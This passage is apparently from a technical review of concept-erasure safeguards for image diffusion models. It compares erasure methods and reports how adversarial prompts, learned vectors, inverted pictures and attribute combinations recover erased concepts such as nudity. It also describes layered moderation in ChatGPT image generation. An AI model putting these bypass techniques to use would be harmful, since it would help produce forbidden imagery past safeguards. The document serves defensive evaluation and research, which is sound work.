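Image quality collapsed between 100 and 500 erased styles. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images. The limited size of the matrices may also contribute, since a matrix with 768 inputs generally can't satisfy 1,000 independent constraints.

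In the test with ten objects, UCE did better than ESD-u. The classifier recognised the erased object in only 2.6% of pictures, and accuracy on the other objects stayed at about 80%. But both teams tested with "an image of a" followed by the name they had used for the edit. ESD-u did better on nudity, which prompts often produce without naming it. In the UCE team's comparison, ESD-u removed 64% of nudity detections and UCE removed 49%. The original ESD study reported 83% for ESD-u with the same prompts and detector, which suggests that small differences between published removal rates mean little.

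### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

A model that no longer draws an umbrella when asked may still be able to draw one. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method can work. With avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when the prompt names it but keeps the ability to draw it. With destruction, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

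The team erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested ESD, UCE and two other methods, gradient ascent and a task vector. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept. The task vector method trains a model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last row gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the model should have kept.

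| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompts | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial prompts | 26.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Learned vector | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Masked picture | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| Picture begun by the original model | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
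| Extra randomness | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 60.4% | 52.2% |

All five methods look successful with ordinary prompts. Their results differ most clearly when the prompt contains a learned vector, a text vector fitted to example pictures that stands for the concept in place of a word. This vector recovered the concept in about two-thirds or more of the pictures from UCE and ESD-x, but almost never after gradient ascent.

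Two tests gave the edited model part of a picture instead of a special text input. In one, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. Models edited with UCE or ESD-x often produced the erased concept, and the UCE model still did so in 42.7% of pictures when the original model ran only the first 5 steps. These early steps largely determine a picture's composition, so the test partly measures how well a model continues a picture that another model started.

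In the other test, the edited model had to fill a masked area in a picture of the concept. The scores barely distinguish the methods because the classifier's input included the unmasked part, and even the unedited model reached only 77.7%. The pictures are more informative and show that the model edited with a task vector still completed a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although it had resisted the learned vector.

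The test with extra randomness made the denoising process more varied and needed no special input. Lu and colleagues kept only the picture closest to the concept from each set of 24, so these rates are not comparable with those for single pictures. The results show that a user who keeps generating pictures may sometimes see an erased concept by chance.

The team also examined what replaced the concept as they strengthened the erasure. After gradient ascent or a task vector, the replacement tended to be a consistent neighbouring subject. After ESD, the replacements varied, as images generated from an empty prompt do. This fits ESD's training target, which depends on the prediction for an empty prompt.

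These results support classing ESD and UCE as avoidance and gradient ascent as destruction, with the task vector in between. But the methods that destroyed the concept most thoroughly also did the most damage elsewhere. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised only about half of the unrelated concepts. Some of gradient ascent's robustness may reflect a general loss of ability, because a model that drew nothing recognisable would pass every test except the last. The study also covered only objects and styles, so it leaves open whether an abstract concept such as violence can be destroyed.

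### Inputs that bypass the prompt

The ESD team wrote in 2023 that nobody could get around their method, even with access to the weights. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of claim with different inputs in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten everyday classes, such as cats and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a detector to measure how often the erased class appeared.

Besides prompts and learned vectors, they tested inverted pictures, which are starting noise calculated from an existing picture so that the model recreates something close to it. Picture-editing software uses the same technique. The table gives the results for an inverted picture with an empty prompt, which was the hardest case for the safeguards on average.

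| Input | Unedited model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompts | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% |
| Learned vector, black-box | – | 41.2% | 35.7% |
| Learned vector, white-box | – | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Inverted picture, black-box | – | 57.3% | 95.2% |
| Inverted picture, white-box | – | 92.9% | 94.9% |

Even with ordinary prompts, ESD and UCE left the class in about a fifth to a quarter of pictures, much more than in Lu and colleagues' study. The two teams used different classes, and a detector that accepts any car is more likely to register a match than a classifier that must choose one exact label. Cars were the hardest class to remove. After ESD, they still appeared in 59.3% of pictures, compared with 10% for birds. Weng and colleagues suggest this is because cars vary too much in appearance.

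Adversarial prompts raised ESD's rate by 40 percentage points and UCE's by 18. Receler, which includes adversarial prompts in its training, stayed at about 15% whether or not the prompts were adversarial.

"Black-box" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the tester has the original model's weights but not the edited ones. This is realistic for edited versions of Stable Diffusion, whose original weights are public. A hosted service that accepts only text wouldn't let users submit a learned vector or starting noise. In a harder version of the black-box test with learned vectors, the rates rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE.

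The figures for inverted pictures need the most caution because, as Weng and colleagues point out, the starting noise retains information about the original. A rate of 95% means the model can usually recreate an umbrella for somebody who already has a picture of one, but it doesn't show that the model can generate a new one. A learned vector also carries information from example pictures, but it has to work with many different starting noises. Learned vectors almost never worked after gradient ascent, so the vector alone probably can't supply what the model has lost.

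The same team built a countermeasure, IRECE, which finds the region of the latent that belongs to the erased concept and replaces it with noise. In the white-box test with inverted pictures, it lowered ESD's rate from 92.9% to 35.1% and UCE's from 94.9% to 54.4%. But anyone with white-box access can leave IRECE out, because it isn't part of the weights.

### Subclasses, combinations and neighbours

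Erased concepts can also return through ordinary words. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each prompt gives an object one of three sizes or none, and likewise for colour and material, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

One study tested six methods, including ESD and UCE, by prompting for each removed object both by name and in combinations. In one example, all the edited models stopped drawing a bird when prompted with "a bird" but still drew one when prompted with "a red bird". A CLIP classifier found the erased object in 30.0% of pictures after UCE and 32.8% after ESD, compared with 92.7% for the unedited model. Failures became more common as prompts moved further from the erased name.

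Erasing a whole category had little effect on its members. After the team erased "vehicle", the model still drew bicycles, and after they erased "food", it still drew pizza. In 7 of the 11 categories, all six methods left the category recognisable in more than 80% of the pictures. For vehicles, the rate was 94.2% after UCE and 94.0% after ESD, compared with 95.7% before erasure.

The two objectives explain this result. An edit for "vehicle" sets a target for that word's vector, and "bicycle" has a different vector. These methods therefore mostly remove a category's name rather than everything in the category. A developer who wants to ban umbrellas, parasols and beach shades has to erase and test each one separately.

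Erasing the variants doesn't necessarily work either. The models still drew couches after all 63 attribute combinations of "couch" were removed in a single step. Removing them one after another worked better, but it may also do more damage to the model, since the UCE team had found that repeated rounds of ESD tend to do so.

The edited models also got worse at drawing concepts that should have been preserved, especially those close to the erased one. For example, a model edited to erase "a blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. The classifier recognised the preserved concepts in 92.2% of the unedited model's pictures, 66.9% after UCE and 53.9% after ESD. UCE's developers had found almost no such loss, but the ten objects they tested included a fish, a golf ball and a church, which have little in common.

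Attributes can also move to the wrong object, so that a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produces a blue plant. When Saha and colleagues tested prompts of this form, the unedited model gave the attribute to the other object in 35.0% of pictures. This rose to 52.1% after UCE and 60.9% after ESD. An output filter that checks for couches would not detect this error.

### Filtering the training data

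A developer can also remove unwanted pictures before training, so the model cannot learn from them. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, removing the explicit pictures its filter found. According to the ESD study, training the model this way took 150,000 GPU hours, whereas ESD needs only 1,000 small training steps on a finished model.

On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. ESD-u reduced that to 134, while Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417. The filter may not account for the whole difference between the two versions, because 2.0 also has a different text encoder. These counts don't show that erasure is generally the stronger safeguard, because they come from ordinary prompts, with which erasure works best. ESD and UCE mostly hide an ability that the model still has, so a learned vector has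 more to recover than in a model that learned little about the concept.

The main weakness of data filtering is scale. Stable Diffusion's training data came from a collection of about five billion pictures. If 1% of them were explicit and the filter caught 95% of those, about 2.5 million explicit pictures would remain. A stricter filter would remove more of these but also more swimwear, art and medical pictures. Users reported that the filtered model produced worse pictures. According to the UCE study, the results are also hard to predict, because removing some content can introduce new biases or expose other unwanted content.

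Removal may also fail because the model can recombine permitted concepts. Suppose a developer removes every umbrella from the training data. The model still learns about dome tents, walking sticks and people who hold things above their heads. A user could ask for a small dome of cloth on a stick and get what looks like an umbrella. Combining familiar things in new ways is a large part of what people want from these models, so a developer can't simply switch off this ability.

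It is unclear how often recombination happens. The 417 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 could be due to recombination or to explicit pictures that the filter missed. To prevent recombination, a developer would also have to remove one of the concepts being combined. The developers of GLIDE, an early OpenAI model, removed all people from the training data. A developer who wants to prevent sexual pictures of children would have to remove adult pornography from the data as well as illegal pictures.

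Erasure has the same weakness. In Saha and colleagues' test, a model that had lost "a bird" could still combine the two ordinary words in "red bird". Neither approach is permanent once someone has the weights, because further training on new pictures can teach the model a concept it never had. Weng and colleagues cite a study in which a few pictures were enough to restore an erased concept.

### Newer models

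Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ESD and UCE don't transfer directly to Flux.1 because both were designed for Stable Diffusion's separate cross-attention layers, while Flux processes the text and picture vectors together in the same attention layers. Flux also predicts a velocity, which describes how the latent should move at each step, instead of the noise.

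Concepts are also harder to erase from Flux because its main text encoder, T5, works with whole sentences and gives poor results for single words. When Fan and colleagues searched its vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A developer therefore can't rely on T5's word vectors to find synonyms to erase or neighbouring concepts to protect.

ESD's basic idea carries over to this newer kind of denoising, although in 2025 *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* described ESD as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses the same kind. Fan and colleagues adapted ESD's objective to Flux by replacing the noise predictions with velocities. They compared their method with versions of ESD and UCE on the I2P prompts, and measured quality on 10,000 ordinary captions.

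| Model | Exposed body parts detected | Reduction | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flux.1 [dev], unedited | 605 | – | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 16% | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 48% | 22.48 | 28.07 |
| UCE | 173 | 71% | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 70% | 21.67 | 30.35 |

The older methods ranked differently on Flux than on Stable Diffusion. UCE removed less nudity than ESD-u on Stable Diffusion but more on Flux. It barely affected image quality on Stable Diffusion but reduced it sharply on Flux. A developer therefore can't choose a method for a new model based on its results on an old one. Fan and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods themselves, and a specialist in one of them might get better results.

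The detection counts include armpits, bellies and feet, which many services allow. Excluding these, UCE and EraseAnything++ each left 58 of the original 228 detections.

EraseAnything++ combines the adapted ESD objective with a penalty on attention to the concept's words. It also has a preservation objective, which keeps predictions for unrelated concepts close to the originals and uses synonyms in training. The two objectives often conflict. If L_e is the erasure loss and L_p the preservation loss, each training step looks for the update d that solves

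$$\max_d\ \nabla L_e\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla L_p\cdot d\ge-\varepsilon$$

The constraint allows preservation to get worse by at most ε per unit of step size. If the best update for erasure would exceed this limit, the method adds just enough of the preservation gradient:

$$d=\nabla L_e+\lambda\nabla L_p,\qquad \lambda=\frac{-\nabla L_p\cdot\nabla L_e-\varepsilon}{\|\nabla L_p\|^2}$$

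Suppose ∇L_e = (3, 0), ∇L_p = (−1, 1) and ε = 1. Following only ∇L_e would improve erasure by 9 and worsen preservation by 3. The formula gives λ = 1 and d = (2, 1), which improves erasure by 6 and worsens preservation by 1, the limit set by ε. In practice, EraseAnything++ uses an approximation that needs less computation. The guarantee covers only the unrelated concepts in the training set, so the method may still damage others.

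Synonyms remained a weakness for the older methods on Flux. In a test with ten objects, a CLIP classifier recognised the erased concept in 12.4% of UCE's images when the prompt named the concept directly and 27.5% when it used a synonym. For EraseAnything++, which trains with synonyms, the rates were 12.4% and 18.6%, so this training evidently helps, though some of the gap remains.

Adversarial prompts also still worked against EraseAnything++, succeeding in between 23% and 86% of attempts across four collections. In Fan and colleagues' own results, it had the lowest success rate on only one collection, although they claim it did on all four. On two of the others, ESD-x had lower success rates, at 11% and 25% compared with 23% and 30% for EraseAnything++. This may be partly because the prompts in those two collections were short and stylised, while ESD-x removed very little nudity with the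 ordinary I2P prompts.

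## Hardening erased models against adversarial prompts, and the cost

ESD erases a concept by training the model on one name for it, so a prompt that avoids the name can still produce the concept. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by searching for such inputs during training and erasing the concept for them too. Researchers first used it to make image classifiers resist pictures altered to fool them.

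### Searching and erasing in turn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, treat this as a two-level problem. For an umbrella ban, the inner step looks for an input c* close to "umbrella" that makes the current model draw umbrellas again. The outer step then changes the weights θ so that c* stops working. The steps alternate, because each change to the weights may leave some other input that works. In symbols,

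$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta),\qquad c^*=\underset{c'\ \text{near}\ c}{\arg\min}\ L_{\text{revive}}(\theta,c')$$

L_revive is small if an input makes the model draw the concept again, and L_erase is small if the model no longer draws the concept from c*. L_keep measures how much the model's behaviour on permitted prompts differs from the original model's, and γ is the weight on L_keep.

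The protection term matters because concepts overlap, as umbrellas and tents did in the invented example, so hardening the model against each new input the search finds can damage more permitted pictures.

The team's method, AdvUnlearn, uses ESD's objective to erase concepts. To protect other content, it compares the edited model with the original on 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", filtered by a language model to remove any related to the erased concept. The table shows what each component contributed when the team erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured attack success with prompts optimised against each model, and FID on 10,000 ordinary captions.

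| Method | Part trained | Adversarial search | Protection term | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | No | No | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with search | Denoiser | Yes | No | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | Yes | Yes | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | No | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | Yes | 21.1% | 19.34 |

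In the denoiser, the search lowered attack success by 30 percentage points, but adding the protection term reversed most of that gain. Training the text encoder gave a much better compromise between robustness and image quality. Plain ESD in the text encoder resisted almost every attack without any search, but it also badly damaged ordinary images, with an FID of 59.

### Changing the text encoder or the image model

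Every prompt passes through the text encoder, which is smaller than the denoiser and therefore quicker to train. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the parts responsible for a visual concept are concentrated in the encoder. For objects and styles, training only the encoder's first layer was enough, but resistance to nudity attacks kept improving as they trained more layers.

A hardened encoder can also protect other models that use the same original encoder. When Zhang and colleagues moved theirs to Stable Diffusion 1.5, attack success fell from 95.7% to 16.2%. It was less effective in two models fine-tuned by hobbyists, where attack success fell from 83.1% to 43.0% and from 90.1% to 61.3%.

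The search makes AdvUnlearn slow. Each of its 1,000 training rounds took 79 seconds on one graphics card, for a total of about 22 hours. A faster search cut the total to under three and a half hours, but the attack success rate rose from 21.1% to 28.9%.

*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) hardens the denoiser by applying ESD's training target to the concept's embedding and to everything within a small distance of it. It uses a search that takes less compute. In the paper's tests, attack success on churches fell from 68% with ESD to 38%, while FID on 5,000 captions rose from 19.68 to 23.92. For Van Gogh's style, attack success fell from 36% to 4% and FID rose only from 19.16 to 20.65. Erasing a style changes only the cross-attention layers, which may explain the smaller loss of quality.

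The nearby embeddings also represent other concepts, so erasing them damages those concepts too. After R.A.C.E. erased parachutes, a classifier recognised other objects in 41% of pictures, compared with 57% after ESD. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by penalising large changes to the weights. In the nudity test, this improved FID only from 25.16 to 24.42 and raised attack success from 47% to 62%. Erasing three related words as well lowered attack success by one percentage point and worsened FID to 30.97.

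Receler also works in the image model, but adds small trainable modules to the denoiser and trains those against adversarial prompts.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces S-GRACE, which returns to the text encoder and is meant to make a quick search more accurate. The team found that quick searches often end up at inputs that don't really represent the concept, so the outer step erases the wrong thing. S-GRACE uses CLIP to keep the search close to the concept's meaning. The outer step then pushes the vectors found by the search away from the concept but keeps them somewhat similar to what they were, so an erased umbrella might turn into another object of the same general kind. It also holds 16 prompts fixed, which a language model chooses from words that often occur with the concept but don't mean the same thing,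 such as "rain" or "raincoat" when the concept is an umbrella. Erasing a concept takes about four minutes.

### Robustness without a search for attacks

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also trains the text encoder, but without searching for adversarial prompts. It pairs each forbidden prompt with a permitted one that keeps the rest of the scene. To ban umbrellas, for example, it might pair "a man holding an umbrella" with "a man holding a newspaper". A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their token vectors, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A preservation term keeps the permitted prompts' vectors close to the originals.

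The reasoning is that the image model cannot act on a difference that is no longer in the embedding. Let R_f and R_p be the shares of forbidden and permitted prompts that still produce the concept. Let D be the largest gap that any classifier of a suitable kind can achieve between the share of forbidden prompts it flags and the share of permitted ones. Then

$$R_f\le R_p+D$$

If the best classifier flags 60% of the umbrella prompts and 50% of the newspaper prompts, D is 0.10. If the newspaper prompts produce an umbrella 1% of the time, the umbrella prompts can do so at most 11% of the time. But these rates are averages over a given range of prompts, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. The bound explains why the method might work, but it doesn't guarantee that the method resists adversarial prompts.

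TEA resisted three published collections of adversarial prompts well. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut average attack success from 92.6% to 1.1%, while AdvUnlearn cut it to 1.4%. The CLIP score on 5,000 ordinary captions fell from 31.45 to 30.72 with TEA and to 29.17 with AdvUnlearn. Training TEA on 250 pairs of prompts took about five seconds. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer model, TEA cut attack success from 42.8% to 7.5% and lowered the CLIP score from 32.25 to 31.13. SAFREE kept a higher CLIP score of 31.88 on that model, but 25.1% of the attacks still succeeded.

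*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, by Ahn and Jung, describes a similar method called DES. It trains the encoder to move the vectors of unsafe prompts towards those of safe ones. The training takes 90 seconds and, again, doesn't search for attacks. On four collections of adversarial prompts, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against DES and 1.4% against AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn lowered the CLIP score from 26.46 to 23.82, compared with 25.52 for DES. Ahn and Jung also found that AdvUnlearn sometimes left out parts of harmless prompts, such as the bathroom in a bathroom scene.

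Both teams were testing a rival's method, and differences of a fraction of a point in attack success mean little. Still, the results suggest that much of AdvUnlearn's robustness comes from training the text encoder, and less from the compute-intensive search.

### A comparison on the same concepts

Yin and colleagues compared most of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 50 prompts for each object, 142 for nudity and 101 for violence. They optimised each prompt against the edited model, then generated one picture from it. They reused figures where an earlier study had the same settings and reran the other tests themselves. The first four columns show attack success, and the last two show picture quality on ordinary captions after erasing nudity.

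| Method | Church | Parachute | Nudity | Violence | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.05 | 31.34 |
| ESD | 68% | 60% | 80% | 79% | 14.36 | 30.12 |
| R.A.C.E. | 38% | 38% | 47% | 68% | 16.05 | 29.42 |
| Receler | 6% | 36% | 42% | 86% | 14.10 | 31.02 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 14% | 21% | – | 15.04 | 29.30 |
| S-GRACE | 4% | 0% | 13% | 38% | 15.01 | 29.44 |

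S-GRACE's lead over AdvUnlearn and Receler on churches is a single prompt out of 50, or two percentage points. Its lead on nudity and violence is larger. Receler kept the best picture quality of the hardened models, but its results varied widely between concepts, and on violence it did worse than plain ESD.

Violence is harder to erase than an object such as a church because it can take so many forms. Illegal activity was harder still, and 73% of attacks on that category succeeded even against S-GRACE. Testing a method only on objects and painting styles will therefore overstate how well it works.

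FID figures are comparable only within a study. R.A.C.E.'s nudity model has an FID of 16.05 in Yin and colleagues' tests but 25.16 in those of its developers, Kim and colleagues. One likely reason is that Kim's team used 5,000 captions and Yin's about 30,000, and FID tends to be higher with fewer images.

### Robustness from a broken model

A low attack success rate can be misleading. When Yin and colleagues removed the term in S-GRACE that protects other prompts, attack success on nudity fell from 12.7% to zero. But FID rose from 15.01 to 87.27 and the CLIP score fell from 29.44 to 16.70, because the model no longer produced coherent pictures. Zhang and colleagues found a less extreme case in ScissorHands, another erasure method. It matched AdvUnlearn's 6% attack success on churches, but its FID was 68.02, compared with 18.06 for AdvUnlearn.

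Because either number can look good alone, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, combine them in the Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS). They convert the attack success rate A, in percent, and the FID F into two scores between 0 and 1, then take the harmonic mean:

$$a=1-\frac{A}{100},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+F)},\qquad \text{BEUS}=\frac{2af}{a+f}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so perfect robustness can't fully make up for bad pictures. The next table applies the formula, using natural logarithms, to the S-GRACE variants.

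| S-GRACE variant | Attack success | FID | BEUS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete method | 12.7% | 15.01 | 0.41 |
| No protection for other prompts | 0.0% | 87.27 | 0.31 |
| No attempt to keep a similar substitute | 0.0% | 91.12 | 0.31 |
| Search not guided by meaning | 73.9% | 13.36 | 0.27 |
| Search guided too strongly by meaning | 37.3% | 11.98 | 0.39 |
| Protected prompts from a different language model | 23.9% | 15.26 | 0.39 |

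BEUS penalizes the two broken models only slightly because its logarithm compresses large differences in FID. A model that can no longer draw still scores 0.31, while one that blocked every attack and kept the FID of the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 would score only 0.42. The broken models also score higher than the variant with the unguided search, which draws normally but lets three-quarters of attacks through. Yet that variant is more useful to a service, which could combine it with other safeguards but couldn't use a model that can't draw.

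Models with the same score can also differ greatly in robustness. Two variants both scored 0.39, although attacks succeeded far more often against one of them. A developer would learn more by setting a minimum for picture quality and then comparing how often attacks succeed against the models that meet it.

FID measures only part of the damage. Two of the variants have a lower FID than the unedited model, even though erasure can't have left them more intact. FID on ordinary captions also barely changes when erasure damages concepts related to the erased one. Saha and colleagues show examples in which several methods erased garbage trucks and left the model unable to draw a tow truck.

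### Attacks outside the training

AdvUnlearn's resistance extends beyond the inputs its own search finds. Zhang and colleagues tested it with three other ways of optimising prompts, and for churches none succeeded more than 6% of the time. But replacing a word with a learned vector raised the rate to 36%. For parachutes, the rate rose from 14% with the most successful prompts to 48%, and for garbage trucks from 8% to 44%.

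A learned vector gives an attacker many more possibilities than a prompt because it can take any value, while a prompt must consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Saha and colleagues found an even wider gap.

| Method | Garbage truck, prompts | Garbage truck, learned vector | Nudity, prompts | Nudity, learned vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | 92.0% | 97.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
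| ESD | 40.0% | 93.8% | 44.2% | 86.1% |
| R.A.C.E. | 15.9% | 92.7% | 32.2% | 84.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.0% | 91.3% | 5.4% | 67.7% |
| PARSE | 0.0% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 3.4% |

For garbage trucks, AdvUnlearn did hardly better than ESD when tested with a learned vector, although it appeared to have almost solved the problem when tested with prompts alone.

Saha and colleagues' method, PARSE, repeatedly searches for learned vectors that revive the erased concept and removes their directions from the cross-attention values, unless that would affect concepts it is supposed to keep. Its models had therefore already been hardened against the technique this test used. AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E. also search among vectors during training, but their searches are quicker and stay near the concept's name. Training against the vectors they found evidently didn't protect their models from the ones in this test.

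The size of the gap depends on the test. Learned vectors made AdvUnlearn's model generate nudity in 39.4% of attempts when its developers tested it, 67.7% when Saha and colleagues did, and 6.2% when Ahn and Jung did. However, Ahn and Jung's attack succeeded only 35.1% of the time against the unedited model, compared with 84.9% in the tests by Saha and colleagues. A low rate after hardening may therefore reflect a weak attack, so studies need to report the unedited model's rate too.

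Receler looked fully robust to adversarial prompts on M-ErasureBench, where the erased class appeared in 15.0% of its pictures from ordinary prompts and 14.8% from adversarial ones. It did worse when the input was a learned vector or an inverted picture. It was also less robust to adversarial text prompts in tests by Yin and colleagues, where parachutes appeared in 2% of its pictures with ordinary prompts and 36% with optimised ones.

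Attackers can also use uploaded pictures. Ahn and Jung attacked a version of Stable Diffusion that fills in part of a picture, and 58.2% of attempts produced nudity. AdvUnlearn's text encoder lowered this to 22.1%, though 15.6% of the input pictures had already counted as nude. The encoder could help because these attacks also used an adversarial prompt. It would not help if an attacker inverted a picture into starting noise and left the prompt empty, because the concept would then come from the noise, and AdvUnlearn does not change the denoiser.

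### The value of a higher cost

Defenders of these methods can argue that a safeguard is useful even if some attacks succeed, because fewer people will try to get forbidden pictures if doing so is harder. The prompt results support this for a hosted service that accepts only text, since its users can't submit a learned vector. In AdvUnlearn's own tests, attacks on the church model succeeded 60% of the time with ESD and 6% with AdvUnlearn. If attempts were independent, a user would need about 2 optimised prompts on average against ESD and 17 against AdvUnlearn. The real effort would probably be greater, because the tests optimised prompts with access to the model's weights. Each extra attempt also gives the service another chance to notice the user.

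However, only one person may have to make those repeated attempts. Somebody who finds a working prompt can post it online, and everyone else then needs a single attempt. The developer can then train the model against the new prompt, which takes minutes with a method as fast as S-GRACE, although checking the new version for damage takes longer. For some concepts, even the first person needs few attempts. At S-GRACE's rates, the same calculation gives fewer than three for violence and fewer than two for illegal activity.

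Hardening gives much less protection when people can download the model. AdvUnlearn, TEA and S-GRACE all rely on a hardened text encoder, which users can easily replace with Stable Diffusion's original, public one. R.A.C.E. changes the denoiser, but the unedited denoiser is public too. Hardening can therefore make it harder for these users to recover an erased concept only if the developer has never released the original weights. Even then, they could use learned vectors or train the model further on pictures of the concept, and Farashah and colleagues leave TEA's resistance to such retraining as an open question.

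## Combining safeguards: what each layer adds

Every safeguard described so far misses something. A developer who runs the model on their own servers can use several in sequence, so that a forbidden image reaches the user only if all of them miss it. A further layer adds more if it catches what the others miss and blocks few permitted requests.

### The order of checks in ChatGPT's image generator

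OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the checks in the version released in April 2026. Text classifiers read the request before it goes to the image model, and the system refuses the request if they find a violation. If the request passes, a multimodal language model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies examines all the text and pictures going into the image model and can stop the generation. The same language model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

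OpenAI changed the first of these checks in the next version. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of September 2026, language-model policy checks now decide before generation whether to refuse a request. The card gives no reason for the change, though a written policy is easier to revise than a trained classifier.

Images 2.5 also analyses uploaded pictures and the prompt together. Suppose a service forbids pictures of open umbrellas, and a user uploads a photograph of a man with a closed umbrella and writes "open it". The photograph and the prompt are each acceptable on their own, so separate checks would pass both. Only a check that analyses them together can block the edit before generation.

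The last stage runs after the conversation, when reasoning models and human reviewers look for signs of misuse. OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of it. Both cards describe this review for biological misuse, such as asking for a diagram that could help someone make a toxin. For other subjects, they mention only broader monitoring and enforcement. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, OpenAI also says it bans users who upload known child sexual abuse material.

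### How much two layers catch together

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. In standard mode, the model drew one picture for each. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and by consensus 685 of them broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of the 685 each layer would have caught. The published totals give this breakdown:

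| | Image layer caught | Image layer missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt layer caught | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt layer missed | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The prompt layer caught 77.2% of the forbidden pictures, the image layer caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%. Adding the prompt layer to the image layer gained 8.8 percentage points because it caught 60 of the 87 pictures the image layer missed.

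If the two layers failed independently, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

$$\frac{156}{685}\times\frac{87}{685}\approx 2.9\%$$

If the two layers failed independently, both would miss about 20 of the same pictures. They both missed 27, or 3.9%, so their failures overlap somewhat more than expected. The image layer missed 11% of the pictures whose prompts the prompt layer had caught, and 17% of those whose prompts the prompt layer had missed. But the excess is only seven pictures, which is close to what chance alone could produce.

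The safeguards in other combinations overlap far more. In the T2I-RiskyPrompt tests, 79.0% of prompts produced forbidden content without a filter, and 8.9% still did with four filters running. The filters' separate results imply that this figure would have been about 1.4% if they had failed independently. Most of the difference is probably because only the blocklist dealt well with logos and cartoon characters, so whatever it missed in those categories usually got past the other three as well.

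OpenAI's two layers apply policies on the same subjects, which avoids that problem, but both may let a picture through if the written policy is vague about that kind of picture. Both may also fail when the harm depends on a fact that neither the prompt nor the pixels show, such as whether a real person agreed to the picture. The test may understate these shared failures, because a picture counts as forbidden only if the grader recognises it as forbidden, and the grader could miss the same pictures as the filters.

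### A safer model leaves harder cases

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to replace a forbidden request with a harmless one where possible and draw that. The first run of the 3,112 prompts gave so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again, for a total of 6,944 pictures. Of these, 464 (6.7%) broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode.

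The filters did worse on those 464 pictures. The prompt layer caught 47.8% of them, the image layer 76.9%, and both together 87.5%. The combined layers missed 12.5%, little more than the 12.0% that independent layers would have missed. Combined recall was lower because each layer missed more pictures.

Even so, the share of forbidden pictures that users would have seen was almost the same in both modes. If v is the share of pictures that break the rules and R is the combined recall, the share u that gets through is

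$$u=v\,(1-R)$$

This is 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.87% for standard mode and 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84% for thinking mode. The counts also show what would have happened with fewer layers.

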